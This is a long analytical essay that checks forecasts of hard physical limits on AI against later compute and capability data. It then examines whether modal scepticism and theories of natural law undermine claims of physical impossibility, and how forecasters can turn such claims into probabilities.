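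It is unclear whether better software could raise the 20% figure. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' capacity when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so physics does not limit utilization to 20%. But that model used all of its weights for every token, which makes it easier to use more of a chip's capacity. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but leaves more of the chip idle, so a low percentage can be a sign of an efficient model.

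### Scoring the 2020 forecast

Dettmers's estimate has held up well so far. His two orders of magnitude plus one or two more amount to a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is an increase of about 1,600-fold, which is within his range.

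The comparison is loose because he spoke of orders of magnitude of "capability" without saying how to measure it. Perez, relying on conversations with him, took the limit to be a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, and no published model comes close to that size. If training computation kept growing a little over fourfold a year after Grok 4, it would pass 10,000 times GPT-3's in late 2026.

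His explanation has held up less well. Nvidia's chips from Grok 4's generation perform about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as those from GPT-3's. The remaining factor of about 200 came mostly from using more chips for longer, which he expected poor networking to prevent. Chips also did not stop improving within a couple of years. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has about seven times the 16-bit speed of the 2020 A100. The multi-layer memory he called barely economic is now standard, and the H200 has six stacks of it.

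He also wrongly expected that models would not "improve much further" with the extra computation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Its 2026 figures run from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This increase shows that a forecaster can be right about the amount of computation but badly wrong about its effects. It doesn't show that models can do everything people do, because most of the tasks involve software.

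Dettmers said hardware would fall "very, very far short" of human processing. A single H200 GPU is already in the human range by most of the methods in Carlsmith's report on the brain, but by Dettmers's own estimate it would take a million H200s to match the brain. His claim that AGI is impossible on classical computers has no deadline and remains open, since today's models still make silly mistakes.

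### Scoring the 2025 forecast

The claim that GPUs stopped getting better value in about 2018 can be tested by comparing Nvidia's V100, the leading chip of that time, with its later B200. The V100 sold for about $10,000 and performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, and Nvidia's chief executive said it would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The B200 is therefore 18 times as fast for three or four times the price, which is roughly a fivefold gain in performance per dollar. Most of the one-off features on Dettmers's list cannot explain this gain, because the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, specialised matrix circuits and stacked memory, and the comparison leaves out 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's broader 2024 estimate is that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year.

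Dettmers's claim is better supported for memory, which he considers the real bottleneck. The B200 can read its memory about nine times as fast as the V100, but only two to three times as fast per dollar. His phrase "no longer improve" is still an overstatement. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its next chip, Rubin, would have 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. Dettmers had allowed for faster memory, but as one of the last improvements left.

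His case for an end to scaling is mainly economic, although he calls it physical. He says that better GPUs used to offset the exponential cost of progress, keeping companies' costs roughly linear, but no longer do. But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so costs were already growing exponentially while models were improving quickly. They can't grow like that forever, but the limit depends on how much investors will pay rather than on a law of physics.

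The two-year window runs to December 2027, so it is too early to judge the claim. The first ten months show no slowdown in model progress. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024.

This doesn't prove that scaling still works, because better software also raises the score. Dettmers himself raised a small open model's score from 0% to 24% on a test of fixing real software bugs, largely by correcting the way it called its tools, without making the model larger. He could be right that scaling will end by 2027 but wrong that progress will end with it. If companies do stop building larger models, that will support his argument about hardware only if chips, rather than money or regulators,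 stopped them.

Tim Dettmers now defines AGI to include physical work, so no score on a software test can refute his claim about it. He expects robots to fall short because their training data is expensive and most of the unsolved tasks, such as folding laundry, aren't worth automating. These reasons suggest that nobody will build such a machine, but they don't show that building one is impossible. He also doesn't dismiss present systems. In January 2026 he wrote that agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, should write more than 90% of code and text, and that an AI model had produced more than 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

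### What surveys of experts add

One person's mistakes matter less in a survey than in a single forecast. But survey questions about AI are usually about when something will happen or how likely it is, and seldom about whether it is impossible.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. The definition is demanding, requiring a system to beat 90% of professionals in every occupation it covers, but it covers only mainly non-physical occupations. The result therefore doesn't bear directly on the machine that Dettmers says will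 never exist.

The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI is physically impossible, but also the chances that it arrives in 2110, that governments ban it, that a catastrophe ends the research, and that the panel can't agree on whether it has arrived. The median expert's probability for physical impossibility must therefore be lower than 20%, and could be close to zero.

Perez's forecast in the 2020 thread shows how to separate these possibilities. He gave a 15% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100: 5% for never finding the necessary ideas, 5% for having the ideas but too little computation, and 5% for delays and unknowns. Only the second concerns hardware, and it includes cases where the computers are possible but too expensive.

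Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance that this would happen within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave 121 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. Since the wording changed the answer by 77 years, the researchers probably didn't have a worked-out view of the obstacles.

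The experts may also be too slow to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute said in another 2026 report that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but answering someone who claims to have found a physical limit requires checking their premises.

Averaged forecasts can hide the views even of experts who do think AGI is impossible. The form used in the 2020 thread counted "never" as part of "after 2100". Dettmers believed that AGI would never come if quantum computers failed, and on a friend's advice he put his remaining probability in "after 2100", where it was combined with that of people who merely expected a long wait.

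## Whether doubt about metaphysical necessity extends to the laws of nature

People who call a machine physically impossible mean that nobody could build it given the laws of nature, not just that nobody has. Modal sceptics are philosophers who doubt that we can know much about what could or could not have been the case. If they are right and their doubt covers the laws of nature, even excellent physics would not justify calling a machine impossible.

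### Forms of modal scepticism

Peter van Inwagen defends a moderate version of this doubt in *Modal Epistemology* (1998). He accepts that we know many everyday facts about possibility, for example that a table could have stood a little further to the left. He doubts that we can judge possibility claims far from ordinary life, including some that philosophers rely on, such as the claim that there could be a perfect being. He compares judging possibility to judging distance by eye, which works for a tree across a field but not for a star.

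His best-known example is transparent iron. We can easily picture a physicist accepting a Nobel Prize for discovering it and holding up something that looks like a lump of glass. But the picture leaves out how the iron atoms are arranged and how their electrons respond to light, so it is no evidence about whether iron could be transparent. To imagine transparent iron properly, someone would have to work through that structure in the detail physicists use to explain superconductors. Sodium is a shiny metal, but in 2009 physicists reported that it turns transparent at about two million times atmospheric pressure. They needed calculations and experiments to learn this, because picturing a clear lump of sodium could not have shown it.

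Van Inwagen questions imagination as a source of knowledge, and Kinney had the same worry about emulated brains that run faster than real ones. The worry applies equally to people who call something impossible because they can't imagine how it would work, but not to someone who derives a limit from thermodynamics.

Edouard Machery restricts the doubt further in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). Philosophers often try to find out what something necessarily involves by describing a strange case and asking for a verdict, for example whether someone whose belief is true by luck has knowledge. Machery draws on experiments in which people's verdicts varied with their culture and the order in which they read the cases. He concludes that we should suspend judgement about the necessities philosophers try to establish this way. Physicists don't discover laws by collecting verdicts on strange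 cases, so his argument gives no reason to doubt the laws.

A third version of the doubt is pragmatic. Divers (2018), in *W(h)ither Metaphysical Necessity?*, grants that people understand the concept of metaphysical necessity and can apply it fairly consistently, but asks what we would lose if we stopped using it. He rejects the answer that we would miss truths about what is necessary, because an astrologer could defend astrology the same way. He explicitly exempts laws, causes and dispositions from this challenge. People in many times and places have relied on those concepts, which is good evidence that they serve some purpose, whereas metaphysical necessity is hardly used outside philosophy.

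Divers also separates a statement from the claim that it is necessary. He does not dispute that water is H₂O, but he questions what anyone adds by saying that it is *necessarily* H₂O. Similarly, someone could accept that energy is conserved but doubt that it has to be.

### Reasons to think the doubt spreads

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Modal Science*, argues that nobody can reject metaphysical possibility and keep the nomic kind. He calls a possibility objective if it concerns how things could be, whatever anyone knows or believes. Something is metaphysically possible if it is possible in at least one objective sense. He then defines nomic possibility in terms of metaphysical possibility. If L stands for all the laws of nature together, and ◇ means "it is metaphysically possible that", then

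P is nomically possible if and only if ◇(L and P)

On this definition, someone who can't know what is metaphysically possible can't know what is nomically possible either. Williamson adds that the sceptic's usual question, how we can know that something is possible if it never happens, is just as pressing for nomic possibility.

The obvious reply is to leave out the metaphysics and say that P is nomically possible if it is logically consistent with the laws. Williamson has an argument against this:

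1. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for one planet, Venus, which people saw in the evening and in the morning.
2. The laws of nature don't mention either name, so "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" is logically consistent with them.
3. By the proposed definition, it is nomically possible that Hesperus is not Phosphorus.
4. Objective possibility depends on things and not on their names, so we can replace one name with the other. It is then nomically possible that Hesperus is not Hesperus.
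5. But that is a contradiction, which isn't consistent with anything.

The proposed definition also makes it nomically possible that Venus is a quark, one of the particles inside a proton. Roca-Royes accepted a similar result about Socrates being a dog, but Williamson treats it as a reason to reject the definition. One could repair it by adding to the laws all the truths about which things are identical and what kinds they belong to. Williamson replies that philosophers make the same additions when they try to define metaphysical possibility, so the repaired definition faces the same problems.

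The view John Norton defends in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (2022) is compatible with these added premises. He calls it a mundane fact that George W. Bush is not a donkey, and asks what further fact could turn "is not" into "could not be". Likewise, astronomers discovered that Venus is a planet, and anyone may use that as a premise alongside the laws. The conclusion then holds only given that premise, as with every argument for impossibility that relies on facts about a particular object. Such an argument can show what Venus will and won't do without settling what it could have been.

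Williamson links the two kinds of possibility to defend the metaphysical kind, arguing that science needs objective possibility. In his example, engineers choosing a plan for a bridge can ask whether it will fall if they follow the plan. After a bridge has collapsed, they want to know whether it would have stood if they had followed a different plan. "If they followed the other plan, it did not fall" is useless to them, because they know that it fell. They need a claim about what would have happened, and if scientific theories keep giving useful answers to such questions, that success supports claims of this kind.

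Divers agrees that this is the most promising defence of metaphysical necessity but thinks it is unfinished. He suggests that claims about earlier probabilities could replace many claims about what would have happened. In the bridge example, the engineers could say that, before construction began, a bridge built to the other plan was very unlikely to fall. That seems to be all they need. This approach relies on objective probabilities, but Divers points out that the philosopher David Lewis explained those by what happens in the actual world, without appealing to other possible worlds.

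### Laws that could not have been different

Nomic necessitarians offer another reason to think that doubt about metaphysical necessity extends to the laws of nature. They hold that the actual laws could not have been different, so whatever is physically impossible is also metaphysically impossible. If the two kinds of impossibility coincide, it may seem that doubt about one must also be doubt about the other.

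Livanios distinguishes two versions of this view in *Modal Naturalism, Laws of Nature, and the Asymmetries between Possibility and Necessity*. On the strong version, the actual laws hold in every possible world, meaning every complete way things could have been. On the weak version, they hold in every world where the actual properties exist. The weak version allows a world with no electric charge but with a similar property for which likes attract. Bryant and Wilson (2024) call this imaginary property "schmarge" in *Modal Naturalism*.

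Alexander Bird's argument about salt, which Livanios reports, shows why someone might accept the view. Salt consists of charged sodium and chlorine atoms held together by electrostatic attraction, which Coulomb's law describes. Salt can therefore exist only where Coulomb's law, or something very like it, is true. But the same attraction lets water pull salt apart. If so, salt dissolves in water in every possible world where it exists.

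The main objection is that scientists often reason about laws that don't hold, and get informative answers. Livanios gives the example of gravity that weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For a planet of mass m at distance r from the Sun, with angular momentum J, the equation for the distance would be

m d²r/dt² = (J²/m − k) / r³

where k measures the strength of the Sun's pull. The bracket never changes, so the right-hand side always pushes the planet outwards or always pulls it inwards. The planet would eventually escape or fall into the Sun, unless the two terms balanced exactly. Under the actual law the pull is k/r², which wins at large distances and loses at small ones, and so the planet swings in and out and returns to its starting point.

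The standard theory of counterfactual conditionals counts any conditional as true if its "if" clause is metaphysically impossible. So if inverse-cube gravity is metaphysically impossible, it is true both that the planets would have had stable orbits under it and that their orbits would have been unstable. Yet a physics student who said the orbits would have been stable would lose marks.

Necessitarians reply that physicists can pretend that a law is possible for the sake of argument. This works well for the planets, because we can calculate the orbits from the equation without deciding whether it could have been a law. Mathematicians do the same when they assume something false in order to refute it. Livanios thinks the reply fails for claims about causes. He relies on an argument by Alastair Wilson, a necessitarian, that causal claims in physics entail conditionals about what would happen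 if a law were broken, so treating those conditionals as pretence would make the causal claims pretence too. This is a serious problem for necessitarianism, though the argument depends on a disputed account of causation.

Even if the necessitarians are right, doubt about whether the laws are necessary gives no reason to doubt that they are true. If a law is necessarily true then it is true, but the reverse doesn't follow, so

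probability(the law is true) ≥ probability(the law is necessarily true)

Someone can coherently be 99.9% sure that energy is conserved and only 30% sure that it had to be. Evidence against necessitarianism would lower only the second number.

### Possibility as a matter of evidence

Norton thinks only two kinds of possibility are defensible, logical and empirical. A claim is logically possible if it contains no contradiction. It is empirically possible if the evidence gives it some positive support, and empirically necessary if the evidence compels it. Before anyone had seen the far side of the Moon, the mountains on the near side made it empirically possible that the far side had mountains too. Levitating wizards in another universe are not empirically possible, even if we can't rule them out, because no evidence supports them.

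He accepts nomic and metaphysical possibility only so far as they reduce to these. He thinks a claim of impossibility with no evidence behind it is likely to fail, and gives the round square as an example. The equator of a sphere is a circle. Four equally spaced points divide it into four equal sides, each as straight as a line on a sphere can be, and it looks the same after a quarter turn, so by one reasonable definition of a square, it is a round square.

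Norton's doubt about metaphysical necessity extends to the laws of nature, which he regards as ordinary truths that could have been false and happen to have very broad scope. He compares a theory to a restaurant menu, which lists what will arrive if you order each dish, though the dishes need not all exist already. He doesn't dispute what physicists tell us will happen.

His account changes what "impossible" means, because evidence comes in degrees. He illustrates this with coin tosses, setting the threshold for necessity at 99.9%. The chance of no heads in ten tosses is (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.098%, so at least one head is empirically necessary. With nine tosses the chance is 0.195%, so a head is no longer necessary. If even the faintest support is enough for possibility, something can be possible and yet necessarily fail to happen. He says this of perpetual-motion machines, because our evidence compels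 us to conclude that they will fail but leaves a slight possibility that one will work.

This is a reasonable description of our evidence, but it merges two questions that are better kept separate. One is whether the second law of thermodynamics rules out a given machine, which has a yes-or-no answer. The other is how confident we are in the law, which is a matter of degree.

Gyenis makes a related criticism of Norton's claim that physical possibilities are empirical possibilities. Philosophers of physics usually call something physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of a given theory, and Gyenis uses the example of a completely empty universe to show that this differs from empirical possibility. The equations of every fundamental theory since the seventeenth century have a solution with no matter in it, which for general relativity is flat, empty spacetime. An empty universe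 is therefore physically possible in the usual sense. But it can't be empirically possible, because gathering evidence takes people and instruments, whose existence shows that the universe isn't empty.

The problem is general because physicists support a law with experiments in particular places using particular equipment, so their evidence always includes facts that the law leaves open. Empirical possibility requires consistency with those facts. Physical possibility in the usual sense requires consistency only with the laws, so Gyenis concludes that it falls under what Norton calls *logical* possibility, which requires only consistency with a chosen set of statements.

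Gyenis still sympathises with the evidence-based approach, because some very strange things are possible under the usual notion. In Newton's mechanics, for example, a point-like ball resting on top of a specially shaped dome can start rolling at any moment without a cause. He proposes grading such possibilities by how well the evidence supports their starting assumptions. A ball rolling down a slope on Mars ranks high because we have good evidence that Mars has slopes, while the ball on the dome ranks low because real balls are not points. This grading is useful for ranking scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the laws forbid them.

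### Impossible given the laws

If physical impossibility is a logical conflict with the laws, we can show that something is physically impossible without knowing what is metaphysically necessary. Suppose someone claims that a machine working in cycles at 300 K can erase 10²¹ bits for every joule it uses, on average over the long run. By the Landauer limit, erasing that many bits releases at least 2.9 joules of heat. Energy conservation doesn't allow the machine to release 2.9 joules for each joule it takes in, so the claim contradicts the laws. We can work this out from the laws and some arithmetic, without knowing whether the laws could have been different.

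The same argument works if, as Humeans hold, laws only summarise what happens everywhere and always. If the summary is true, no such machine exists at any time or place, because it would be an exception.

One might object that this explains only why the machine *will not* exist, whereas "impossible" should mean that it *could not*. The objection has some force, because many things that will never exist are physically possible. Perhaps nobody will ever make a solid gold sphere a kilometre across, but no law forbids it. A sphere of pure uranium-235 that size, by contrast, would explode long before anyone finished it. This definition of impossibility therefore requires a way to tell laws from accidents, but that need not involve other possible worlds. Divers notes that, on Lewis's account, which generalisations are laws depends only on what happens in the actual world. For Lewis, the laws are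 the generalisations in the best overall summary of the facts, one that covers a great deal in few words. That summary includes nuclear physics but not the absence of giant gold spheres.

Ilmari Hirvonen, Rami Koskinen and Ilkka Pättiniemi (2021), in *Modal Inferences in Science*, describe two ways in which scientists support claims about possibility, neither of which depends on a theory of metaphysical necessity. Scientists can infer what is possible from what they observe, including the results of their interventions. For example, an experiment in which a reversible operation lost only a seventieth of kT ln 2 supports the claim that so small a loss is possible. Repeated failures, such as those of perpetual-motion machines, can support a claim of impossibility. These inferences are fallible, like nearly all empirical ones. Scientists can also hold a theory or model fixed and work out what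 is possible relative to it. Their conclusions are then more certain, but only within the theory, as with the machine said to erase 10²¹ bits per joule.

Bryant and Wilson give science a larger role. Their modal naturalism says that science is our primary and best source of evidence about what is possible. A *descriptive* modal naturalist says only that this is how people in fact come to know such things, and allows that a much cleverer being might work them out by pure thought. A *prescriptive* one says that at least some of this knowledge is out of reach without science, even in principle. They also grade views by how much science can tell us about objective possibility:

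| Grade | What scientific evidence can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Show what the laws allow, and nothing about wider possibility | Nothing travels faster than light |
| 1 | Add to the metaphysical possibilities we recognise | Spacetime can be curved |
| 2 | Remove some of them | Salt cannot fail to dissolve in water |
| 3 | Remove whole structures | Perhaps no spacetime could have more than eleven dimensions |
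| 4 | Show what possibility itself is | Possible worlds are branches of the quantum wavefunction |

A claim that something is physically impossible needs only grade 0, which Bryant and Wilson don't count as modal naturalism. They say that if the laws of nature could have been different, physics shows that faster-than-light travel is a "mere" physical impossibility. Someone who says a faster-than-light processor is physically impossible is claiming no more than that.

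In *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?* (2017), Peter Hawke argues that van Inwagen's kind of modal scepticism can even help defend our knowledge of the laws of nature against David Hume's doubts about learning from experience. Hume observed that we can easily conceive of nature changing, so that bread, for example, no longer nourishes us tomorrow. He concluded that such a change is possible and that we therefore can't prove the future will resemble the past. A modal sceptic can refuse to grant that these exotic changes are possible, since conceiving of them is no better evidence of possibility than picturing transparent iron.

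Hawke's argument is a clever use of modal scepticism, but it doesn't fully answer Hume. Refusing to say that a change is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Hume's followers can also reply that they need only epistemic possibility, because if nothing we know rules out the change, we still need a reason to expect it won't happen. Even so, the argument shows that someone can become more sceptical about remote possibilities without becoming less confident about the laws.

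### Proving possibility and proving impossibility

Under Williamson's definition, modal scepticism affects claims of possibility more than claims of impossibility. If P contradicts the laws, it is not metaphysically possible for P and the laws to be true together, because no contradiction is possible in any sense. P is therefore nomically impossible. This argument assumes only that contradictions can't be metaphysically possible, which van Inwagen, Machery and Divers have no reason to deny.

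To show that P is nomically possible, one must show that P and the laws really could be true together. Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence, since there may be one nobody has noticed. A mathematical model in which both hold is much stronger evidence, because it proves that they are consistent. But on Williamson's view even consistency is not enough, as the example of Venus and the quark shows. An actual case settles the matter, but Williamson points out that the claims that are hard to judge are about things that have never existed or happened.

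If a claim contradicts the known laws of nature, adding undiscovered laws cannot remove the contradiction. But an undiscovered law may still rule out a claim that is consistent with the known ones. For example, conservation of energy allows a ship to take heat from the sea and turn all of it into work, but the second law of thermodynamics forbids this. No additional law could allow a ship to create energy from nothing, though physicists could discover that energy conservation is false.

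Freitas and Merkle correctly observe that a single feasible design proves possibility, whereas a proof of impossibility has to cover every design. Deriving a contradiction can still be enough to prove impossibility, but only if the premises cover everything that P describes, and premises that cover every possible design are hard to find. Bickerton's argument about the Moon, for example, ruled out at most a projectile that carries all its explosive with it.

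Bryant and Wilson describe an asymmetry that seems to point the other way. They say that discoveries of possibility support modal naturalism whether or not the laws could have been different. If spacetime is curved, then curved spacetime is possible. Discoveries of impossibility tend to support it only if the laws could not have been different, because otherwise they show only what the actual laws forbid. Livanios takes them to conclude that modal naturalists should be nomic necessitarians, and he makes three objections:

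- Even claims of possibility are not neutral. Scientists reason usefully about laws that don't hold, which suggests that the laws could have been different.
- People who think that the laws could have been different can still learn some metaphysical necessities from science, such as that water is H₂O.
- They can't learn that the fundamental laws are metaphysically necessary, but on their view there is no such fact to learn, so this is no defect.

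The last objection is clearly right, since nobody can be at fault for failing to discover something that isn't true. The other two are more debatable. The first depends on rejecting the reply that scientists only pretend. The second assumes that "water is H₂O" is metaphysically necessary, but Norton regards it as a fact about chemistry combined with a decision about how to use the word "water".

None of these objections affects the asymmetry in Williamson's definition, because Bryant and Wilson are concerned with what is impossible in the widest sense, while the derivation concerns only what is impossible given the actual laws. The derivation succeeds whether Livanios or the necessitarians are right. If Livanios is right, some possible worlds have inverse-cube gravity, but the actual laws don't hold in those worlds, so P and the actual laws aren't true together in any of them. If the necessitarians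 are right, the actual laws hold in every possible world, and anything that contradicts them is impossible in the widest sense too.

Livanios's own proposal also shows that claims of possibility are much harder to settle than claims that something contradicts the laws of nature. He suggests counting as metaphysically possible whatever the actual laws allow and whatever results from "modest" changes to them, such as a different value for a constant of nature. He admits that he can't define a modest change precisely, but a claim that something contradicts the actual laws doesn't depend on that definition.

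### Doubting the laws themselves

Physicists could be wrong about what the laws are, and this ordinary scientific doubt weakens claims of physical impossibility. If the neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light in 2011 had really done so, physicists would have had to revise relativity, and anyone who had relied on it to rule out faster-than-light processors would have lost their main premise. But no measurement of the actual universe can show which other laws, if any, were possible. People who disagree about that can still expect the same result from every experiment.

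Norton illustrates ordinary doubt with the steady-state theory, which some cosmologists held in the mid-twentieth century. According to this theory, the universe looks the same at all times. Since the universe is expanding, new matter would have to appear continuously to fill the gaps, which would violate energy conservation. The necessary rate is only about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, far too low to detect in a laboratory. The evidence now strongly favours the big bang, but Norton thinks it leaves a very small chance that the steady-state theory is right.

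Even if that theory were true, it would do little to make a perpetual-motion machine possible. A hydrogen atom contains about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules of energy, so a cubic kilometre of space would gain about 0.15 joules in a billion years. How much a possible error in a law weakens a claim of impossibility therefore depends on how large the error could be in the case at hand. Norton points out that no known law of physics applies without exception. General relativity fails at very small scales, and quantum theory fails where gravity is very strong, but neither failure affects a chip at room temperature.

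Doubt about metaphysical necessity could turn into doubt about the laws of nature if, as some philosophers believe, we can learn from experience only if laws make things happen. Otherwise, such doubt doesn't help us decide which physical limits to trust. The Landauer limit and the Bekenstein bound on storage rest equally on laws that might have been different, but we have good reason to trust the Landauer limit more because the experimental evidence for it is much stronger.

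## What forecasts and threat models need from a claim of impossibility

Anyone who uses a physical limit to forecast what computers will do in 2040 assumes that today's laws of nature will still hold then. Some philosophers think this assumption is justified only if laws *govern* events, meaning that they make things happen. If they are right, such forecasts depend on metaphysics as well as physics. Someone who thought that laws merely summarise what happens could then accept all the physics behind the Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing a bit, and still have no reason to expect the limit to hold tomorrow.

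### Do laws have to govern events?

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong made the best-known argument for this view in 1983, and Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, sets it out. Suppose that every piece of copper anyone has tested has conducted electricity. Armstrong reasons as follows:

1. The best explanation is a law by which being copper *necessitates* conducting electricity.
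2. It is rational to believe the best explanation, so we may believe in this law.
3. The law entails that copper nobody has tested conducts electricity too.

On the simplest Humean view, the law that copper conducts is just the fact that all copper, tested and untested, conducts. This doesn't explain why the tested copper conducts, because it only restates that fact and adds a claim about untested copper, which doesn't explain it either. Armstrong concluded that Humeans have no reason to expect the next piece of copper to conduct. He thought the laws could have been different, so he was not a nomic necessitarian, but he held that the laws we have force events to be regular.

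Beebee replies that governing laws could themselves lapse. Copper and conductivity might have a necessary connection that holds for all time, or they might only have had one so far. Either hypothesis explains the tests, but only a timeless connection guarantees that copper will conduct tomorrow. She imagines God gluing the two properties together for a few billion years and then removing the glue. Inferring "always" from "so far" requires reasoning from the past to the future, which is what Armstrong was trying to justify.

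John Foster, whom Beebee quotes, objected that a law that stops holding on a certain date is more mysterious than one that always holds, because nothing makes that date special. She answers that "so far" doesn't name a date, and that someone who doubts whether the past is a guide to the future has no reason to find change more puzzling than constancy. This is a fair answer to a sceptic, but the rest of us will probably side with Foster. His reason doesn't require laws that govern, though. If we may reject arbitrary dates, a Humean may also prefer "all copper conducts" to "all copper conducts until Tuesday". *On Induction* (2013) defends Armstrong, arguing that his solution works even if the "so far" hypothesis explains the evidence equally well.

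Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), attacks the second step. The best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot", so before believing it we need a reason to think the truth is among the candidates. Even the best of six horses may be more likely to lose the race than to win it. Van Fraassen also complains that Armstrong supports the step with little more than a rhetorical question, asking what would be rational if this is not.

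Harjit Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, assumes that Beebee is right and that nobody can convince the sceptic, but thinks Humeans still have a problem of their own. We don't expect a pattern to continue if we think it is a coincidence. Between 2000 and 2009, for example, cheese consumption in the United States closely tracked the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets, but nobody makes plans based on that. If nothing explains why nature is regular, it seems Humeans shouldn't expect any of its patterns to continue. Bhogal concedes that this simple version of the argument fails, because Humeans can deny that the patterns lack an explanation. Beebee points out that scientists usually explain one regularity by a wider one, as when aerodynamics explains why emus can't fly. But Bhogal thinks a refined version of the argument may be fatal to the Humean view.

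Even if it is, forecasters have little to worry about. We are far more certain that copper will conduct electricity tomorrow than of any philosophical theory of laws. If the Humean view implied that we had no reason to expect this, the sensible response would be to reject that view.

### Does any number change?

Forecasters can disagree about the metaphysics of laws and still agree on what a physical limit implies. If a Humean, a follower of Armstrong and a nomic necessitarian are each 99.9% sure of the laws behind the Landauer limit, they will all calculate that a one-gigawatt data centre at 300 K could erase at most about 10³⁷ bits in a year, because it uses 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules and each joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. They will also agree on the probability that some machine beats this figure, because nothing in the calculation depends on whether the laws govern events, summarise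 them or could have been different.

General doubt about the future gives no support to a forecast that someone will build a record-breaking machine. A forecaster's metaphysics could affect how confident they are in the laws, and a Humean persuaded by Bhogal might trust them less, so one might object that the test is unfair. But that doubt would apply equally to the forecast that the data centre will switch on in the morning. If the laws stopped holding, the chips would be at least as likely to stop working as to beat the Landauer limit.

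Laws that change over time are not an exception, because whether they change is a question for physicists. By comparing different kinds of atomic clock, physicists have limited any present drift in the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, to roughly one part in 10¹⁸ a year, or one part in 10¹⁶ over a century. If the clocks did reveal a drift, Humeans and necessitarians would have the same reason to revise their forecasts.

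People also appeal to undiscovered physics. Some almost certainly exists, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why it would affect the machine in question. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call a theory "adequate" if it predicts the relevant features of a system accurately enough, whether or not it is strictly correct. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, though not for the electrons in an atom. Van Fraassen may be right that countless theories nobody has thought of fit all our evidence, but because that evidence includes many tests on ordinary matter at room temperature, most of those theories will give nearly the same answers for an ordinary chip.

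### Turning a claim into a probability

Forecasters do need a way to allow for mistakes in the argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a report calling a catastrophe impossible tells us only that it is impossible *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. For a claim of impossibility, P(X | A) is zero, so only the second term is left. Suppose we are 99% sure that the argument is sound, and would give X a 10% chance if it were not. X then keeps a probability of 1% × 10%, or 0.1%.

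Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may be inadequate, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In an argument for physical impossibility, the laws are the theory, and the conditions and bridging assumptions make up the model. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

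Ord and colleagues give the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as an example of a failed model. The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Mistakes in calculation are common too. Hospital studies suggest that staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. One safety argument for an American particle collider took about 30 steps to show that the risk of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the risk it estimated.

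The model usually deserves the most doubt in arguments about AI. Someone who is almost certain of the physical laws may be only 57% sure of the whole argument if it relies on a doubtful bridging assumption. The table shows the remaining probability of X.

| Confidence in the argument | X has a 1% chance if it fails | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.43% | 4.3% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
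| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The same reasoning applies to near-certain predictions. If an argument implies that a technology is 99.9% likely to arrive, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, the forecast should usually be well below 99.9%.

### If the argument fails

The probability of X if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to choose. A natural starting point is the probability one would have given X if nobody had made the argument, because an unsound argument provides little evidence about X. For example, someone who ruled out data centres in orbit because of the cooling argument, and then learns that it is unsound, should go back to a forecast based on launch costs and repair missions rather than jump to 50%.

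The starting point then needs adjusting for how far X exceeds the limit. For example, a room-temperature chip that erases eight bits per operation has a ceiling of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. If the chip needs to erase only one bit, the ceiling rises eightfold, which would allow a chip with 10²⁰ operations per joule but not one with 10²⁵. The 10²⁵ chip should therefore get a much lower probability, because fewer of the possible mistakes would allow it.

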